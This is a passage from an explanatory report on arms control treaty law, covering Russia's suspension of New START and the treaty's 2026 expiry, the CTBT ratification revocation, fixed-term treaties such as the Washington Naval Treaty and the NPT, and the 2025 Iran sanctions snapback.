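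Russia promised not to use the plutonium for weapons. The suspension did not interrupt any inspections, because international monitoring of the disposal had not begun. In October 2025 the Russian parliament voted to denounce the agreement, and Putin signed the law on 27 October.

### New START

New START allowed each side eighteen inspections a year at the other's bases. By February 2023 the two countries had carried out 328 inspections and exchanged more than 25,000 notifications, many about the movement of missiles and bombers. These figures come from *The United States Accuses Russia of Not Complying with New START Treaty* (2023), a note in an American journal of international law.

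Both governments had agreed to halt inspections in March 2020 because of the pandemic. When the United States tried to resume them in August 2022, Russia declared all its sites temporarily exempt, arguing that American visa and travel restrictions kept its own inspectors out. The United States answered that the treaty allowed exemptions only for specific problems at specific sites. In November Russia called off a meeting of the commission that handled such disputes. In January 2023 the State Department found that Russia had violated the treaty by refusing both the inspections and the meeting.

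On 21 February 2023 Putin announced that Russia was suspending its participation in New START, stressing that it was not withdrawing. A week later he signed the suspension into law. The table shows what each side then did. The American entries come mostly from Johnson's *Sealing Pandora's Box*, a 2025 article in a Georgetown law journal.

| Treaty activity | Russia | United States |
|---|---|---|
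| On-site inspections | Refused from August 2022 | Stopped admitting Russian inspectors in June 2023 |
| Twice-yearly data on forces | Stopped | Withheld from March 2023, but published overall totals in May |
| Notices of the status and location of weapons | Stopped | Stopped in June 2023 |
| Flight data from missile tests | Stopped | Stopped by June 2023 |
| Notice of missile launches | Continued under a 1988 agreement | Continued |
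| Limits on warheads, missiles and bombers | Promised to observe them until the treaty ended | Continued to observe them |

The United States described its steps as countermeasures. These are acts that would normally break a treaty, but international law lets an injured state use them to make the other side comply, as long as they are proportionate and reversible. Washington could therefore withhold its data while maintaining that New START still bound both countries.

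### Was the New START suspension lawful?

Russia's main argument was a fundamental change of circumstances. Its foreign ministry said the United States was openly seeking Russia's "strategic defeat", which contradicted the principles in the treaty's preamble, and that Russia would not have signed without those principles. The ministry also alleged a material breach. The United States had converted 56 submarine missile launchers and 41 B-52 bombers so that they could no longer carry nuclear weapons, and had stopped counting them, but Russia did not accept that the conversions were genuine. The United States declared 800 launchers and bombers in March 2023, the most the treaty allowed, so counting the disputed 97 would have brought its total to 897.

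Johnson calls Russia's suspension of New START a violation but addresses the law in only one footnote, where he says the treaty provides for withdrawal but not suspension. He notes that Russia relied partly on Article 62 of the Vienna Convention and that the United States considered the suspension illegal.

Article 62 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties lets a state suspend a treaty because of changed circumstances, even if the treaty has no suspension clause. Russia's case therefore depends on whether it met the article's conditions. Because the United States never joined the Convention, those conditions would apply between the two countries as customary law.

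Russia's case fails on several of these conditions. The political hostility of 2023 did not transform its duties under New START, which were still to limit its weapons and admit inspectors. Hostility between the two countries was also foreseeable. Russia's own breach of international law had caused the change, which rules out the plea. Washington was arming Ukraine because Russia had invaded it in violation of the UN Charter, to which the United States is also a party.

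The claim of material breach at least concerned the treaty's central limits. But Russia had complained about the conversions since 2018 and still agreed in 2021 to extend the treaty for five years, so it is hard to believe that the conversions defeated the treaty's purpose. Even with a valid ground, Russia should normally have given three months' notice, and it gave none.

Russia may have suspended New START more for leverage than for legal reasons. Heather Williams, an American nuclear policy expert quoted by Johnson, thinks Russia probably tried, without success, to use the treaty to make the United States stop supporting Ukraine. According to The Moscow Times, deputy foreign minister Sergei Ryabkov demanded that Washington change its "hostile policy" and claimed that even formal steps towards resuming participation would break Russian law. But the suspension law let Putin resume participation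 whenever he chose. In December 2023 Russia rejected an American proposal for talks on nuclear risks, and the suspension lasted until the treaty expired.

### Revoking the test-ban ratification

Putin raised the idea of revoking Russia's ratification of the CTBT in early October 2023. Both houses of parliament approved it that month, and he signed the law on 2 November, according to Meduza's *Putin signs law revoking Russia's ratification of Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2023). He said he wanted to match the United States, which signed the treaty in 1996 but never ratified it. The revocation left the treaty with 35 of its 44 required ratifications.

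Russia could not use the CTBT's withdrawal clause because the treaty was not in force, and the Vienna Convention does not provide for revoking a ratification. Koplow (2023), in *Russia, the CTBT, and International Law*, finds that states have rarely tolerated such revocations, though the UN Secretary-General, who acts as depositary for many treaties, has occasionally accepted them.

As a signatory of the CTBT, Russia still has a duty under Article 18 of the Vienna Convention not to defeat the treaty's purpose. It renounced the same duty for START II. The duty is narrower than an obligation to obey the treaty, but it probably covers nuclear tests. In 2016 the five recognised nuclear powers declared that a test would defeat the CTBT's purpose, and the Security Council endorsed that view.

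Article 18 covers states that have only signed a treaty and states that have ratified one not yet in force, but the duty ends differently for each. A state that has ratified is released if entry into force is "unduly delayed". Russia could perhaps have argued this after 27 years, but did not. A state that has only signed is bound until it makes clear that it does not intend to join.

Koplow considers whether the revocation itself made that intention clear, which would have freed Russia to test. He thinks it probably did not, since Putin wanted parity with the United States, which is still a signatory. He concludes that the revocation probably had no practical legal effect. Pavel Podvig, a specialist on Russian nuclear forces, similarly told The Moscow Times in 2023 that Russia would have left the treaty altogether if it had wanted to resume testing.

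The remaining duty is easy to escape. The United States ended its obligations as a signatory of the International Criminal Court's statute by declaring that it would not ratify. Russia or the United States could do the same with the test-ban treaty, without a notice period. If the treaty were in force, a party would have to give six months' notice and state its reasons for withdrawing.

### Threats to resume testing

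In late October 2025, President Trump announced he had ordered the Pentagon to begin testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. Lewis and Stein (2025), in *A Return to Nuclear Testing*, point out that the Department of Energy, not the Pentagon, tests American warheads, and that it already tests them in many ways without nuclear explosions. Some people thought Trump meant nuclear explosions and others thought he meant missile flights. Later statements by the vice-president and the defence secretary did not settle the question.

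Putin replied on 5 November that Russia would respond in kind if the United States or any other signatory carried out a full-scale test. Kommersant reported that the Russian government had told the defence ministry and the state nuclear company to ready the Novaya Zemlya test site in the Arctic as a precaution. In September 2026 the foreign ministry said Russia was still observing the testing moratorium that the Soviet Union declared in 1990. In mid-November Mikhail Ulyanov, Russia's ambassador to international organisations in Vienna, still said the nuclear powers could avoid a return to testing, Vedomosti reported. He also dismissed American accusations that Russia and China had tested in secret, saying Washington had offered no evidence.

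The CTBT's network monitors the world for explosions, and Russia says that its 32 facilities in the network are certified and working. Russia kept sending their data after revoking its ratification, although no state has a legal duty to do so until the treaty enters into force. A very small explosion could go undetected, and the on-site inspections that might settle a suspicion are also unavailable until the treaty is in force. Revocation therefore did not end any existing verification, but it made inspections a slightly more distant prospect.

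### Verification under suspension and after withdrawal

If Russia had given notice to leave New START on 21 February 2023, it would have owed inspections and data until 21 May, and neither country would have had to observe any limit after that. Russia suspended the treaty instead, which kept the limits formally in place for almost three more years but immediately ended the remaining means of checking them.

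The United States could still count Russia's missile silos, submarines and bombers by satellite, but not the warheads on each missile, which inspectors used to check at the bases. In its last declaration, in September 2022, Russia reported 1,549 deployed warheads, one below the limit. If it had then added one warhead to each of 100 missiles, its total would have been 1,649, and satellite images would probably have shown nothing unusual. The State Department reported in January 2024 that it was "unable to verify" whether Russia was within the limit.

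The records also go out of date. Inspectors compare what a state has declared at a base with what they find there, and after two or three years without notifications the old declarations are of little use. A resumed treaty would need new declarations and a round of inspections before either side could rely on the numbers. Article 72's ban on obstructing resumption might not prevent any of this. Hollis found the rule so little explored that he could not say whether it would stop a suspending state from building up its forces beyond the treaty's limits.

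An open withdrawal removes more of a treaty than a suspension does, but it gives the other parties a definite date after which they can plan without the treaty. After a suspension, they have to decide whether to keep limiting themselves in exchange for a promise they can't check. NATO's members observed the CFE ceilings for nearly sixteen years after Russia's suspension, which was easy because their forces were well below them. The United States stayed within New START's limits until the treaty expired.

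Suspension would do less harm to verification than withdrawal if the suspending state later resumed the agreement. Russia did not resume any of these agreements. It denounced the plutonium agreement after nine years of suspension and left the CFE Treaty after almost sixteen, and New START expired before inspections resumed.

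## Fixed terms, expiry and extension

New START had a fixed term and expired in 2026 without either side withdrawing. Most arms control treaties have no expiry date. The Partial Test Ban Treaty, for example, continues indefinitely, subject to its withdrawal clause, and Jacobson (1984), in *The Crisis in Arms Control*, calls it a prototype for the nuclear treaties that followed. A treaty with a fixed term can also include a right to withdraw, and either side could have left New START early on three months' notice.

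A government that wants to leave a treaty with no end date must give notice and take the blame. A fixed-term treaty lapses unless the government that wants to keep it persuades the others to extend it, so as the end date approaches, bargaining power shifts to whichever side would lose less from expiry.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that state A gains 10 units from a treaty and state B loses 1. B would lose 3 units from damaged relations if it announced a withdrawal. If the treaty has no end date, B stays without compensation, because losing 1 unit is better than losing 3. If the treaty expires next month, B can leave by doing nothing, so A must offer it more than 1 unit to extend. A would still benefit if it offered almost 10, so B can hold out for far more than its own loss. If B asks for too much, or A thinks B is bluffing, the treaty will lapse even though an extension could have benefited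 both.

### The Washington Naval Treaty

In 1922 the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy agreed in Washington to limit their battleships and aircraft carriers. The United States and Britain could each keep 525,000 tons of battleships, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each. The five also largely stopped building battleships for ten years, and a treaty signed in London in 1930 extended the halt until the end of 1936.

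The Washington treaty was to run until 31 December 1936 and then continue unless one of its five parties gave two years' notice. Notice from any one party would end it for all of them, so Britain and the United States could not keep it in force without Japan.

Japan gave notice on 29 December 1934, two days before the deadline for ending the Washington Naval Treaty at the close of 1936. Its navy resented a tonnage limit three-fifths the size of the American and British limits and wanted equality. The powers met in London in December 1935 to negotiate a replacement, but Japan left the talks the next month, and the treaty ended on schedule.

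The treaty's approaching end did encourage countries to prepare for it. Japan's naval staff asked for designs of a much bigger battleship in October 1934, before the government gave notice. This led to the *Yamato*, almost twice as heavy as the treaty allowed, which Japan began building in November 1937. Japan also built cruisers whose guns it could later swap for larger ones, and support ships that it could convert into aircraft carriers. Britain started two new battleships on 1 January 1937, the first day after the limits lapsed, so it too had finished much of the design work by then.

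The evidence of building in advance, in the strict sense, is weaker. Japan, Britain and the United States began no battleship above the limits while the treaty was in force. Italy laid down two in October 1934 and declared them at the treaty's limit of 35,000 tons each, but each exceeded 40,000. Since Italy concealed the excess, this looks like cheating rather than preparation for the treaty's end. The expiry date alone does not explain Japan's preparations. Japan had occupied Manchuria in 1931 and announced its departure from the League of Nations in 1933, and its navy would probably have sought a larger fleet under a treaty with no end date. But every navy knew from the date when it could start building and when it had to be ready.

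Jacobson contrasts the two naval treaties, which critics have attacked for endangering security, with the durable Rush-Bagot agreement of 1817, which limits American and British warships on the Great Lakes. Rush-Bagot has no end date, and either side can end it on six months' notice. The United States gave that notice in 1864, during its civil war, but took it back a few months later. The agreement has probably lasted more because Britain and the United States stopped being rivals than because of its exit terms.

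### The NPT's first twenty-five years

The United States and the Soviet Union both wanted the NPT to last indefinitely. Several governments that would have to forgo nuclear weapons objected, including Italy, West Germany and Switzerland. The Italian delegate compared a permanent treaty to an "iron corset" that changing conditions might burst. The Swiss argued that nobody could make such a promise in a field developing so fast, and that a fixed period would give the nuclear powers time to limit their own arsenals.

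Italy proposed that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty last a set number of years and then renew automatically for every government that had not given six months' notice. According to Graham, in *The Duration of the Nuclear NonProliferation Treaty*, this would have avoided the main danger of a simple fixed term, which is that parties expecting the treaty to end on a known date would feel pressure to be ready to obtain nuclear weapons immediately afterwards.

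The Americans and Soviets instead offered a conference, and their proposal became Article X(2). Twenty-five years after the NPT took effect in 1970, a majority of its parties would decide whether it should continue indefinitely or for "an additional fixed period or periods". The plural matters because the treaty would have expired at the end of a single fixed period, while a series of periods could have continued without limit.

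As 1995 approached, some governments spoke as if the NPT would expire that year. India, which had never joined, called for a replacement. Nigeria warned that some states might have no incentive to extend the treaty unless the nuclear powers gave them binding assurances against nuclear attack. Graham, then the chief lawyer of the American arms control agency, published his article in 1989 to rebut the idea that the treaty would expire. He argued that the conference could choose only among the options in the text, and that if it reached no decision the treaty would continue. He added that the conference could not attach new conditions, because these would require an amendment, which every nuclear power in the treaty would have to approve.

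The negotiating record supports Graham. No government in the negotiations had argued that the NPT would end after twenty-five years, and Egypt accepted the clause only on the understanding that the treaty could not end then. The wording is less helpful to him, because a treaty that would continue anyway does not need to be "extended". Graham was also a government lawyer defending his government's preference. The argument mattered for bargaining, because governments that wanted concessions would have much more leverage if a deadlocked conference would end the treaty.

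The conference on extending the NPT opened in New York in April 1995. Canada collected more than 100 signatures for indefinite extension, a clear majority of the parties, while Indonesia and other non-aligned states proposed successive 25-year terms. On 11 May the conference extended the treaty indefinitely without a vote. Supporters had enough votes to win, but a contested result would have permanently bound a large minority to a treaty they had voted against making permanent.

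In return, the nuclear powers accepted principles drawn up largely at South Africa's suggestion. They promised to complete a comprehensive test ban by 1996, to negotiate a ban on producing nuclear material for weapons, and to make "systematic and progressive efforts" to reduce their arsenals. The parties also agreed to strengthen the reviews they hold every five years. A separate resolution, sponsored by the United States, Britain and Russia, called for a Middle East free of nuclear weapons. Arab governments had demanded it because Israel was outside the NPT.

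The extension was immediate and permanent, but the promises depended on what governments did later. Governments completed the test ban treaty in 1996, but it has never entered into force, and negotiations on nuclear material had still not begun three decades later. In 2010 the parties agreed to hold a 2012 conference on the Middle East zone, but it did not take place. Egypt walked out of an NPT meeting in protest in 2013.

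When the treaty became permanent in 1995, the non-nuclear states lost a scheduled chance to bargain, which under Indonesia's proposal would next have come in 2020. Critics complain that these states gave away their only leverage, but it is less clear that they could have used it. Most of them want the treaty because it keeps their neighbours from building bombs, so letting it end would have hurt them as much as the nuclear powers. Their leverage was probably strongest in 1995, when the nuclear powers badly wanted permanence and could still be refused it.

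### New START's only extension

New START's ten-year term began on 5 February 2011. The treaty allowed one extension, which needed no new vote in the US Senate because the Senate's original consent covered the clause, but Russia had to pass a law to extend it.

In 2020 the Trump administration tried to use New START's approaching expiry to get a wider agreement. It offered a one-year extension if the United States and Russia both froze their total warhead numbers, including the short-range weapons that the treaty did not cover. Russia accepted a one-year freeze but not the American demand for verification, and the talks stalled. Joe Biden took office sixteen days before the treaty was due to expire and agreed to the full five-year extension, which took effect on 3 February 2021, with two days left.

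Eric Edelman, a former Pentagon official, criticised this choice in a 2021 paper for the defence think tank CSBA. He noted that Victoria Nuland, later a senior official under Biden, had called for a shorter extension that depended on Russia negotiating in good faith about short-range and novel weapons. Mitch McConnell, the Senate Republican leader, complained that Biden "gave it up for free".

The complaint is sound only if Russia would have made concessions in return for an extension, and the failed talks of 2020 suggest that it would have conceded little. A short extension was also risky because, if the clause allowed only one, a one-year extension in 2021 would have used it up. The two countries would then have needed a new treaty by February 2022, the month Russia invaded Ukraine. But the full extension did not lead to negotiations on a successor, and after Russia suspended the treaty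 in 2023, it provided few of its benefits in its remaining years.

### The offer to keep the limits

By 2025 the United States and Russia had used up New START's extension clause, so prolonging the treaty would have required a new legal agreement and probably another vote in the US Senate. On 22 September President Putin proposed that both countries informally observe the treaty's main limits for a year after it expired. The United States and the Soviet Union had done something similar in 1977, when their five-year agreement limiting missile launchers expired and both governments announced that they would continue to observe it while they negotiated.

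The White House press secretary said Putin's proposal sounded "pretty good", according to the Arms Control Association's *Russia Proposes One-Year New START Extension*. President Trump told a reporter it sounded like a good idea. But the offer did not include verification, as the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* notes, and Washington never formally answered it. American and Russian officials reportedly discussed a six-month understanding in Abu Dhabi in the treaty's last days. The Kremlin confirmed those talks but the United States did not, according to Liang's (2026) *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty*.

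The treaty expired on 5 February 2026. Trump called it badly negotiated and "grossly violated", and said he wanted a modernised treaty instead. The next day Thomas DiNanno, the State Department's senior arms control official, told a disarmament conference in Geneva that a future agreement had to cover all Russian nuclear weapons and China's growing arsenal. He said Russia's lead in short-range weapons put the United States at an "intolerable disadvantage". China's ambassador replied that his country would not join nuclear disarmament talks at this stage.

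Russia's position shifted within a week. On the day of expiry, the Russian Foreign Ministry declared in its *Statement of the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Russia Concerning the Expiration* (2026) that Russia and the United States were "no longer bound by any obligations" and were free to choose their next steps. On 11 February Foreign Minister Sergey Lavrov told parliament that Russia would still respect the limits, but only as long as the United States did.

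Schneider (2026) argues in *No Extension of the New START Treaty?* that Trump was right to refuse an extension. The best argument for refusing is that Russia had stopped admitting inspectors, so the United States would have received only a promise it could not check. Rose Gottemoeller, who led the American negotiators of New START, warned the Senate that if the United States ignored Russia's offer and began expanding its deployed forces, Russia could add warheads to its missiles faster than the United States could.

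The United States would have given up little by accepting an informal freeze, since it could have ended it at any time, but the freeze would also have offered little protection. The refusal makes most sense if Washington wanted to be free to enlarge its forces in response to China. If the aim was a better treaty, the refusal had led to no negotiations by late November.

### What each side has deployed since

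The best public figures are estimates. *Russian nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) covers Russia's forces as of March 2026. The American figures come from *United States Nuclear Weapons 2026*, in which Argentina's defence university (UNDEF) summarises a companion study in Spanish.

| Estimated deployed warheads | Russia | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Land-based long-range missiles | 892 | 400 |
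| Submarine missiles | 704 | 970 |
| Bomber bases | 200 | 300 |
| Short-range bombs | None counted as deployed | 100 |
| Total | 1,796 | 1,770 |

These totals do not show that either country has passed New START's limit of 1,550, because the treaty counted each bomber as one warhead however many it could carry. The United States has about 1,370 warheads on missiles, which leaves it below the limit even with its bombers added. Russia has 1,596 on missiles, slightly above the limit, but Kristensen and colleagues judge that it appears to have stayed within the treaty's limits. Their estimate relies on satellite images, official statements and old treaty data, and is not precise enough to confirm a difference of 46 warheads. They expect such estimates to become less reliable each year without new data.

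Both countries could expand their deployed arsenals quickly. Kristensen and colleagues calculate that Russia could increase its deployed warheads by up to 60 percent. It could arm its bombers within days, but fully loading its submarines would take months, and refitting its land-based missiles could take years. Before the expiry, Knox warned in *Nuclear Weapons Without Limits?* (2026) that the two countries could field hundreds of extra weapons within weeks and double their deployed forces within a few years.

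The US Air Force has said it is ready, if ordered, to put extra warheads on its 400 Minuteman missiles, which now carry one each, and to restore nuclear weapons to its whole B-52 fleet. According to Kommersant's *США готовы установить дополнительные ядерные боеголовки на ракеты Minuteman III*, 30 of the 76 bombers are now equipped only for conventional weapons. The navy could also reopen the four of 24 launch tubes it disabled on each submarine under the treaty, though The War Zone's *What the Sunset of Key U.S.-Russia Nuclear Deal Could Mean* says it is unclear how much work that would take.

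Semafor's *US weighs expanding its nuclear weapons arsenal* (2026) reported on 10 February that the navy had already begun loading more missiles onto some submarines. If so, the navy must have prepared while the treaty was still in force, much as the navies of the 1930s did. But the report needs confirmation, because it cites no official for the claim and calls the missiles ICBMs, which are land-based.

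The two governments have since added to their demands. In August a Russian source told Kommersant that there was no dialogue on the subject and that Moscow saw no point in making new proposals. On 20 October the Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, called the lack of a treaty "extremely dangerous" and urged talks, but insisted that they take account of British and French weapons, according to VietNamNet's *Nga cảnh báo về khoảng trống nguy hiểm trong kiểm soát*, which relays the Russian broadcaster RT. The United States still wants to include China, which has more than 600 warheads, while the United States and Russia have more than 5,000 each, according to AP's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026).

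The Shenzhen declaration of 19 November set no date for the three presidents' promised dialogue on nuclear risks and did not mention negotiations on a treaty, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). Putin said that nobody would be forced to comply with the declaration.

### What happens if nobody acts

| Design | Example | If the parties do nothing | Who can end the treaty |
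|---|---|---|---|
| Unlimited duration with an exit clause | Partial Test Ban Treaty | It continues | No single party, but any party may leave |
| Minimum term, then automatic continuation | Washington Naval Treaty | It continues | Any one party, for all of them |
| Automatic renewal | Italy's proposal for the NPT | It renews for another term | No single party, but any party may leave at the end of a term |
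| Automatic expiry | American-Soviet launcher agreement, 1972 | It ends | Nobody needs to |
| Extension by consent | New START | It ends | Either side, by refusing to extend |
| Conference decision | NPT until 1995 | It continues, on Graham's reading | A majority, by choosing a last fixed period |
| Periodic review | NPT since 1995 | It continues, even if the review fails | No review conference, but any party may leave |

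Periodic review best protects a treaty against accidental loss, but it gives dissatisfied members little influence. NPT review conferences in 2015 and 2022 ended without an agreed final document, and every party's duties stayed the same. Extension by consent gives each side a veto, which may force a serious negotiation or let a government drop the treaty without announcing anything. Negotiators can also set different end dates for different limits, as in the 2015 Iran nuclear deal.

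The timing of the extension decision also matters. Suppose a ten-year treaty bans a warship that takes two years to design. If the parties decide in the last week, a cautious navy has to start designing at the end of year eight, before it knows the result. Its rivals will notice and do the same, which makes an extension less likely. If the parties must decide by the end of year seven, the navy can wait for the answer and still have its design ready when the treaty ends. But if the extension is refused, all the parties spend the last three years bound by a treaty they know is ending, with time to prepare for its expiry.

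## Sanctions and other responses agreed in advance

Besides setting when a state may leave, a treaty's members can agree in advance how to respond if one leaves or breaks the rules. If they wait until it happens, they must agree on a response while the offending state lobbies friendly governments, any one of which can block action by the Security Council if it has a veto there. After North Korea left the NPT, the Council took nearly four years to impose sanctions.

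Suppose leaving a treaty is worth 8 units to a state. The other members would like to impose a penalty of 20, but the state sees only a 30 percent chance that they will agree on one. It expects to lose 0.3 × 20 = 6, so it leaves. Now suppose the members have already agreed on a milder penalty of 12 that takes effect unless they cancel it, and the state sees an 80 percent chance that the penalty will take effect. It expects to lose 0.8 × 12 = 9.6, so it stays.

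A fixed penalty has drawbacks too. The state knows the penalty in advance and can prepare for it, for example by finding other trading partners. If that cuts the penalty from 12 to 9, the state expects to lose only 7.2 and leaves after all. The members also lose the freedom to adapt their response to the circumstances.

### How snapback worked

In July 2015 Iran agreed with China, France, Germany, Russia, Britain, the United States and the European Union to limit its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. Western governments worried that Iran would cheat once the sanctions were gone and that Russia or China would veto their return. Security Council Resolution 2231, which endorsed the deal, therefore provided for a vote on whether to keep the relief. Unless the Council voted to keep it, the sanctions would return, so a veto could not block them.

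The middle column gives the procedure in the resolution, which the United Nations reprinted in *Security Council, Adopting Resolution 2231 (2015), Endorses Joint Comprehensive Agreement* (2015). The last column shows how the procedure worked in 2025.

| Time | Procedure | What happened in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Day 0 | A state in the deal notifies the Council of what it believes is "significant non-performance" | France, Germany and Britain gave notice on 28 August |
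| Day 10 | If no Council member has proposed a resolution to continue the relief, the Council's president must do so | South Korea, as president, proposed one |
| By day 30 | The Council votes on it | It failed on 19 September |
| Midnight GMT after day 30 | Six earlier sanctions resolutions apply again, unless the Council decides otherwise | They returned on 27 September, New York time |

Any permanent member that wanted the sanctions back could veto the resolution to continue the relief. The complaining state did not have to prove its case, and it could call off the process if the dispute was settled within the thirty days. To reassure companies, the resolution that endorsed the deal exempted contracts signed before the sanctions returned, as long as they were consistent with the deal and the Council's resolutions. The arrangement would lapse on 18 October 2025, ten years after the deal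 took effect, if no state had used it. The resolution also ruled out treating the deal as a precedent for any other state.

The procedure was lopsided because a state could complain about any participant's failure to perform, but the only consequence was the return of sanctions on Iran. If the United States broke the deal, Iran's remedy was to stop meeting its own commitments. The resolution noted Iran's statement that it would also do this if the sanctions came back.

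### The American exit and the attempt of 2020

President Trump withdrew the United States from the Iran nuclear deal in May 2018 and restored American sanctions, which also threatened foreign companies that traded with Iran. The deal was a political agreement with no exit clause, so he did not have to give notice. Iran stayed within the limits for about a year and then began to exceed them in stages.

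In August 2020 the United States tried to extend a UN arms embargo on Iran that was due to expire that October, but only the Dominican Republic voted with it in the Security Council. Six days later Washington notified the Council of Iranian violations to start the thirty-day process for restoring UN sanctions. In a letter circulated by the United Nations (2020), it argued that its 2018 exit from the nuclear deal affected only a "non-binding political arrangement" and left its rights under Resolution 2231 intact.

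In August 2020 the United States tried to restore UN sanctions on Iran under Security Council Resolution 2231, arguing that it was still a participant in the 2015 nuclear deal. The text supports this argument more than most governments admitted, because the resolution lists the United States by name among the participants and contains no rule for losing that status. But Trump had announced in 2018 that he was ending American participation, and it is hard to accept that a state can abandon an arrangement and still enforce it against another member. Thirteen of the other fourteen Council members objected, and no Council president put a resolution to the vote. When Washington declared the sanctions restored in September, almost no other government applied them. The Biden administration dropped the claim in February 2021.

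Even when a response takes effect without a vote, governments still have to agree that the state that triggered it had the right to do so. The drafters could have avoided the dispute over that right by adding one sentence on whether a state that leaves the deal can still file a complaint.

### The European snapback of 2025

France, Germany and Britain had never left the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran. By June 2025 Iran held about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, while the deal allowed at most 300 kilograms, enriched to no more than 3.67 percent. When the three governments gave notice that August to restore UN sanctions, they offered to postpone them for up to six months if Iran readmitted inspectors, accounted for its uranium and resumed talks with the United States.

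The resolution to continue the sanctions relief needed nine votes and got four, from Russia, China, Pakistan and Algeria, so it failed without a veto. It still mattered that the vote was on continuing the relief, because Russia and China would have vetoed a resolution to impose the same sanctions.

Russia and China still deny that the sanctions returned. At a Council meeting in March 2026, Russia argued that the three European governments and the United States had lost the right to use snapback because of their "chronic violations" of the deal, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Debates Iran Nuclear Programme amid Dispute over ‘Snapback’ Sanctions*. Russia and China hold that Resolution 2231 expired on schedule in October 2025, ending the Council's work on the Iranian nuclear issue.

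This argument is weaker against the Europeans than it was against the United States. France denied having violated the deal, although the three governments had kept some missile-related sanctions that they were due to lift in 2023. More importantly, the resolution requires only that a complaining state be a participant, not that it has complied with the deal. The resolution also cancels the October expiry if the earlier sanctions have already returned, so the date matters only if the snapback was invalid.

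The threat of snapback did not keep Iran within the limits. Iran complied until the American exit, but it was also receiving the deal's benefits, so its compliance is weak evidence that the threat worked. After 2018, American sanctions took away most of those benefits, which left Iran with much less to lose. The Europeans also hesitated to trigger snapback because it would end the deal and could be used only once. They waited until it was about to expire and triggered it with seven weeks left.

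### What governments have enforced since

The restored resolutions freeze Iranian assets abroad, ban arms deals with Iran and restrict its missile programme. The European Union and Britain brought back their own sanctions within days, including an EU ban on importing Iranian crude oil. American sanctions were already in force, so the added economic pressure came mostly from Europe, whose trade with Iran had shrunk after 2018. Russia and China do not apply the UN measures. According to VOA, the United States accuses Russia of breaching them by supplying Iran with attack helicopters in January 2026.

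The Council has not managed to monitor the sanctions. The committee that oversees them did not meet in the year after its revival, according to Arab News' *UN sanctions committee paralyzed as nuclear watchdog refers Iran to Security Council*. The members of its panel of independent experts had not been appointed, because appointments required consensus. On 17 September 2026 Russia and China vetoed an extension of the panel's mandate, while eleven members voted in favour and Pakistan and Somalia abstained (Nichols, 2026, *Russia, China end mandate for independent monitoring of UN sanctions on Iran*).

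The quarrel spread to the Council's other work. The National's *Iran sanctions dispute paralyses UN Security Council in record eight month deadlock* (2026) reports that by August 2026 the members had still not agreed on who would chair any of the Council's committees that year. The elected and incoming members called this the longest such delay in the Council's history. Pakistan proposed settling the other chairs separately. Massoud (2026) reported on 1 October, in *US pushes for new UN multilateral body to monitor Iran sanctions*, that the United States has since sought a new multinational body to monitor the sanctions. The Siasat Daily's *Russia, China veto UN bid to monitor Iran sanctions* (2026) describes one model, the monitoring team that several governments set up outside the Council after Russia ended the expert panel on North Korea.

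Snapback prevented Russia and China from vetoing the sanctions, but they could still block the means of enforcing them. The drafters could have reduced this problem by naming a standing monitor in Resolution 2231 or letting the UN Secretary-General appoint the experts, though they could not have made Russia and China comply.

Snapback has not brought Iran back to its limits either. On 9 September 2025, during the thirty days, Iran and the IAEA agreed in Cairo on a way to resume inspections, but Iran warned that restored sanctions would end the arrangement. Arab News' *No sign Iran is rebuilding nuclear sites* reports that more than a year later the agency's director, Rafael Grossi, was still calling for the arrangement to be revived, and that his inspectors could not account for the 440 kilograms. The American and Israeli attacks make it impossible to isolate the effect of the sanctions,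 because inspections of the bombed sites had stopped before the Europeans acted. Snapback cannot be used again, so any new UN sanctions need the consent of Russia and China, which is why NDTV's *UN Nuclear Watchdog Chief Urges Iran To Grant Access* describes the IAEA's referral of Iran to the Council in September 2026 as largely symbolic.

### Proposals for withdrawal from the NPT

Penalizing withdrawal is harder to justify than penalizing a breach, as Resolution 2231 did, because a state that follows the exit clause has done nothing unlawful. After North Korea's exit, several governments looked for ways to make leaving the NPT less attractive without abolishing the right to leave. Bunn and Timerbaev collected the proposals made up to 2005, the year an NPT conference ended without any substantive agreement. In 2009 the Security Council unanimously adopted Resolution 1887, which took up some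 of these proposals.

| Proposal | Who made it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A state stays responsible for violations it committed before leaving | UN panel of former leaders and officials, Japan, United States | Resolution 1887 affirms it |
| The Security Council meets promptly after any notice of withdrawal | United States | In Resolution 1887 the Council undertakes to address any notice "without delay" |
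| Inspectors immediately check the compliance of a state that gives notice | UN panel | Not adopted |
| A state that leaves gives back imported nuclear equipment and material, or dismantles it | European Union, Japan | Resolution 1887 encourages suppliers to demand a right of return |
| Inspections continue after withdrawal | European Union | Resolution 1887 urges suppliers to require this for what they export |

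The Council fully adopted only the proposals that changed existing rules least. States were already responsible under general treaty law for earlier breaches, and the Council could always meet to discuss a withdrawal. A promise to discuss a notice also leaves the veto in place. The proposals on return and continued inspection would have given departing states new duties, but on these the Council only encouraged or urged suppliers to act.

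Many non-aligned governments resisted the stronger proposals. They argued that Article X gives every party a sovereign right to leave and that a conference could not attach conditions to that right without amending the treaty. They also objected to accepting new burdens while the nuclear powers kept their weapons. Russia took a middle position in 2005. It supported political measures that would make states more responsible in deciding to withdraw, provided the measures did not lead to revising the treaty.

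Suppliers can avoid the legal objection by writing the conditions into their own contracts, because the buyer's duty then rests on its consent to the contract rather than on the NPT. Since 1978, American law has required nuclear cooperation agreements to let the United States demand the return of material and equipment if the buyer ends its inspection agreement with the IAEA. Withdrawal from the NPT would normally end that agreement.

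Such clauses cover only what a state has imported. The Soviet Union gave North Korea a research reactor and trained its engineers, but North Korea then learned to mine uranium and build its own reactors and separation plant, which no supplier could have recalled. A supplier also cannot take back knowledge, and shipping home a used power reactor is hardly practical. Bunn and Timerbaev propose keeping inspectors in all of a departing state's peaceful nuclear plants, because the state acquired them while promising to use them only for peaceful purposes. That would cover home-built plants too, but only if the state let the inspectors in.

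### Trade limits on outsiders

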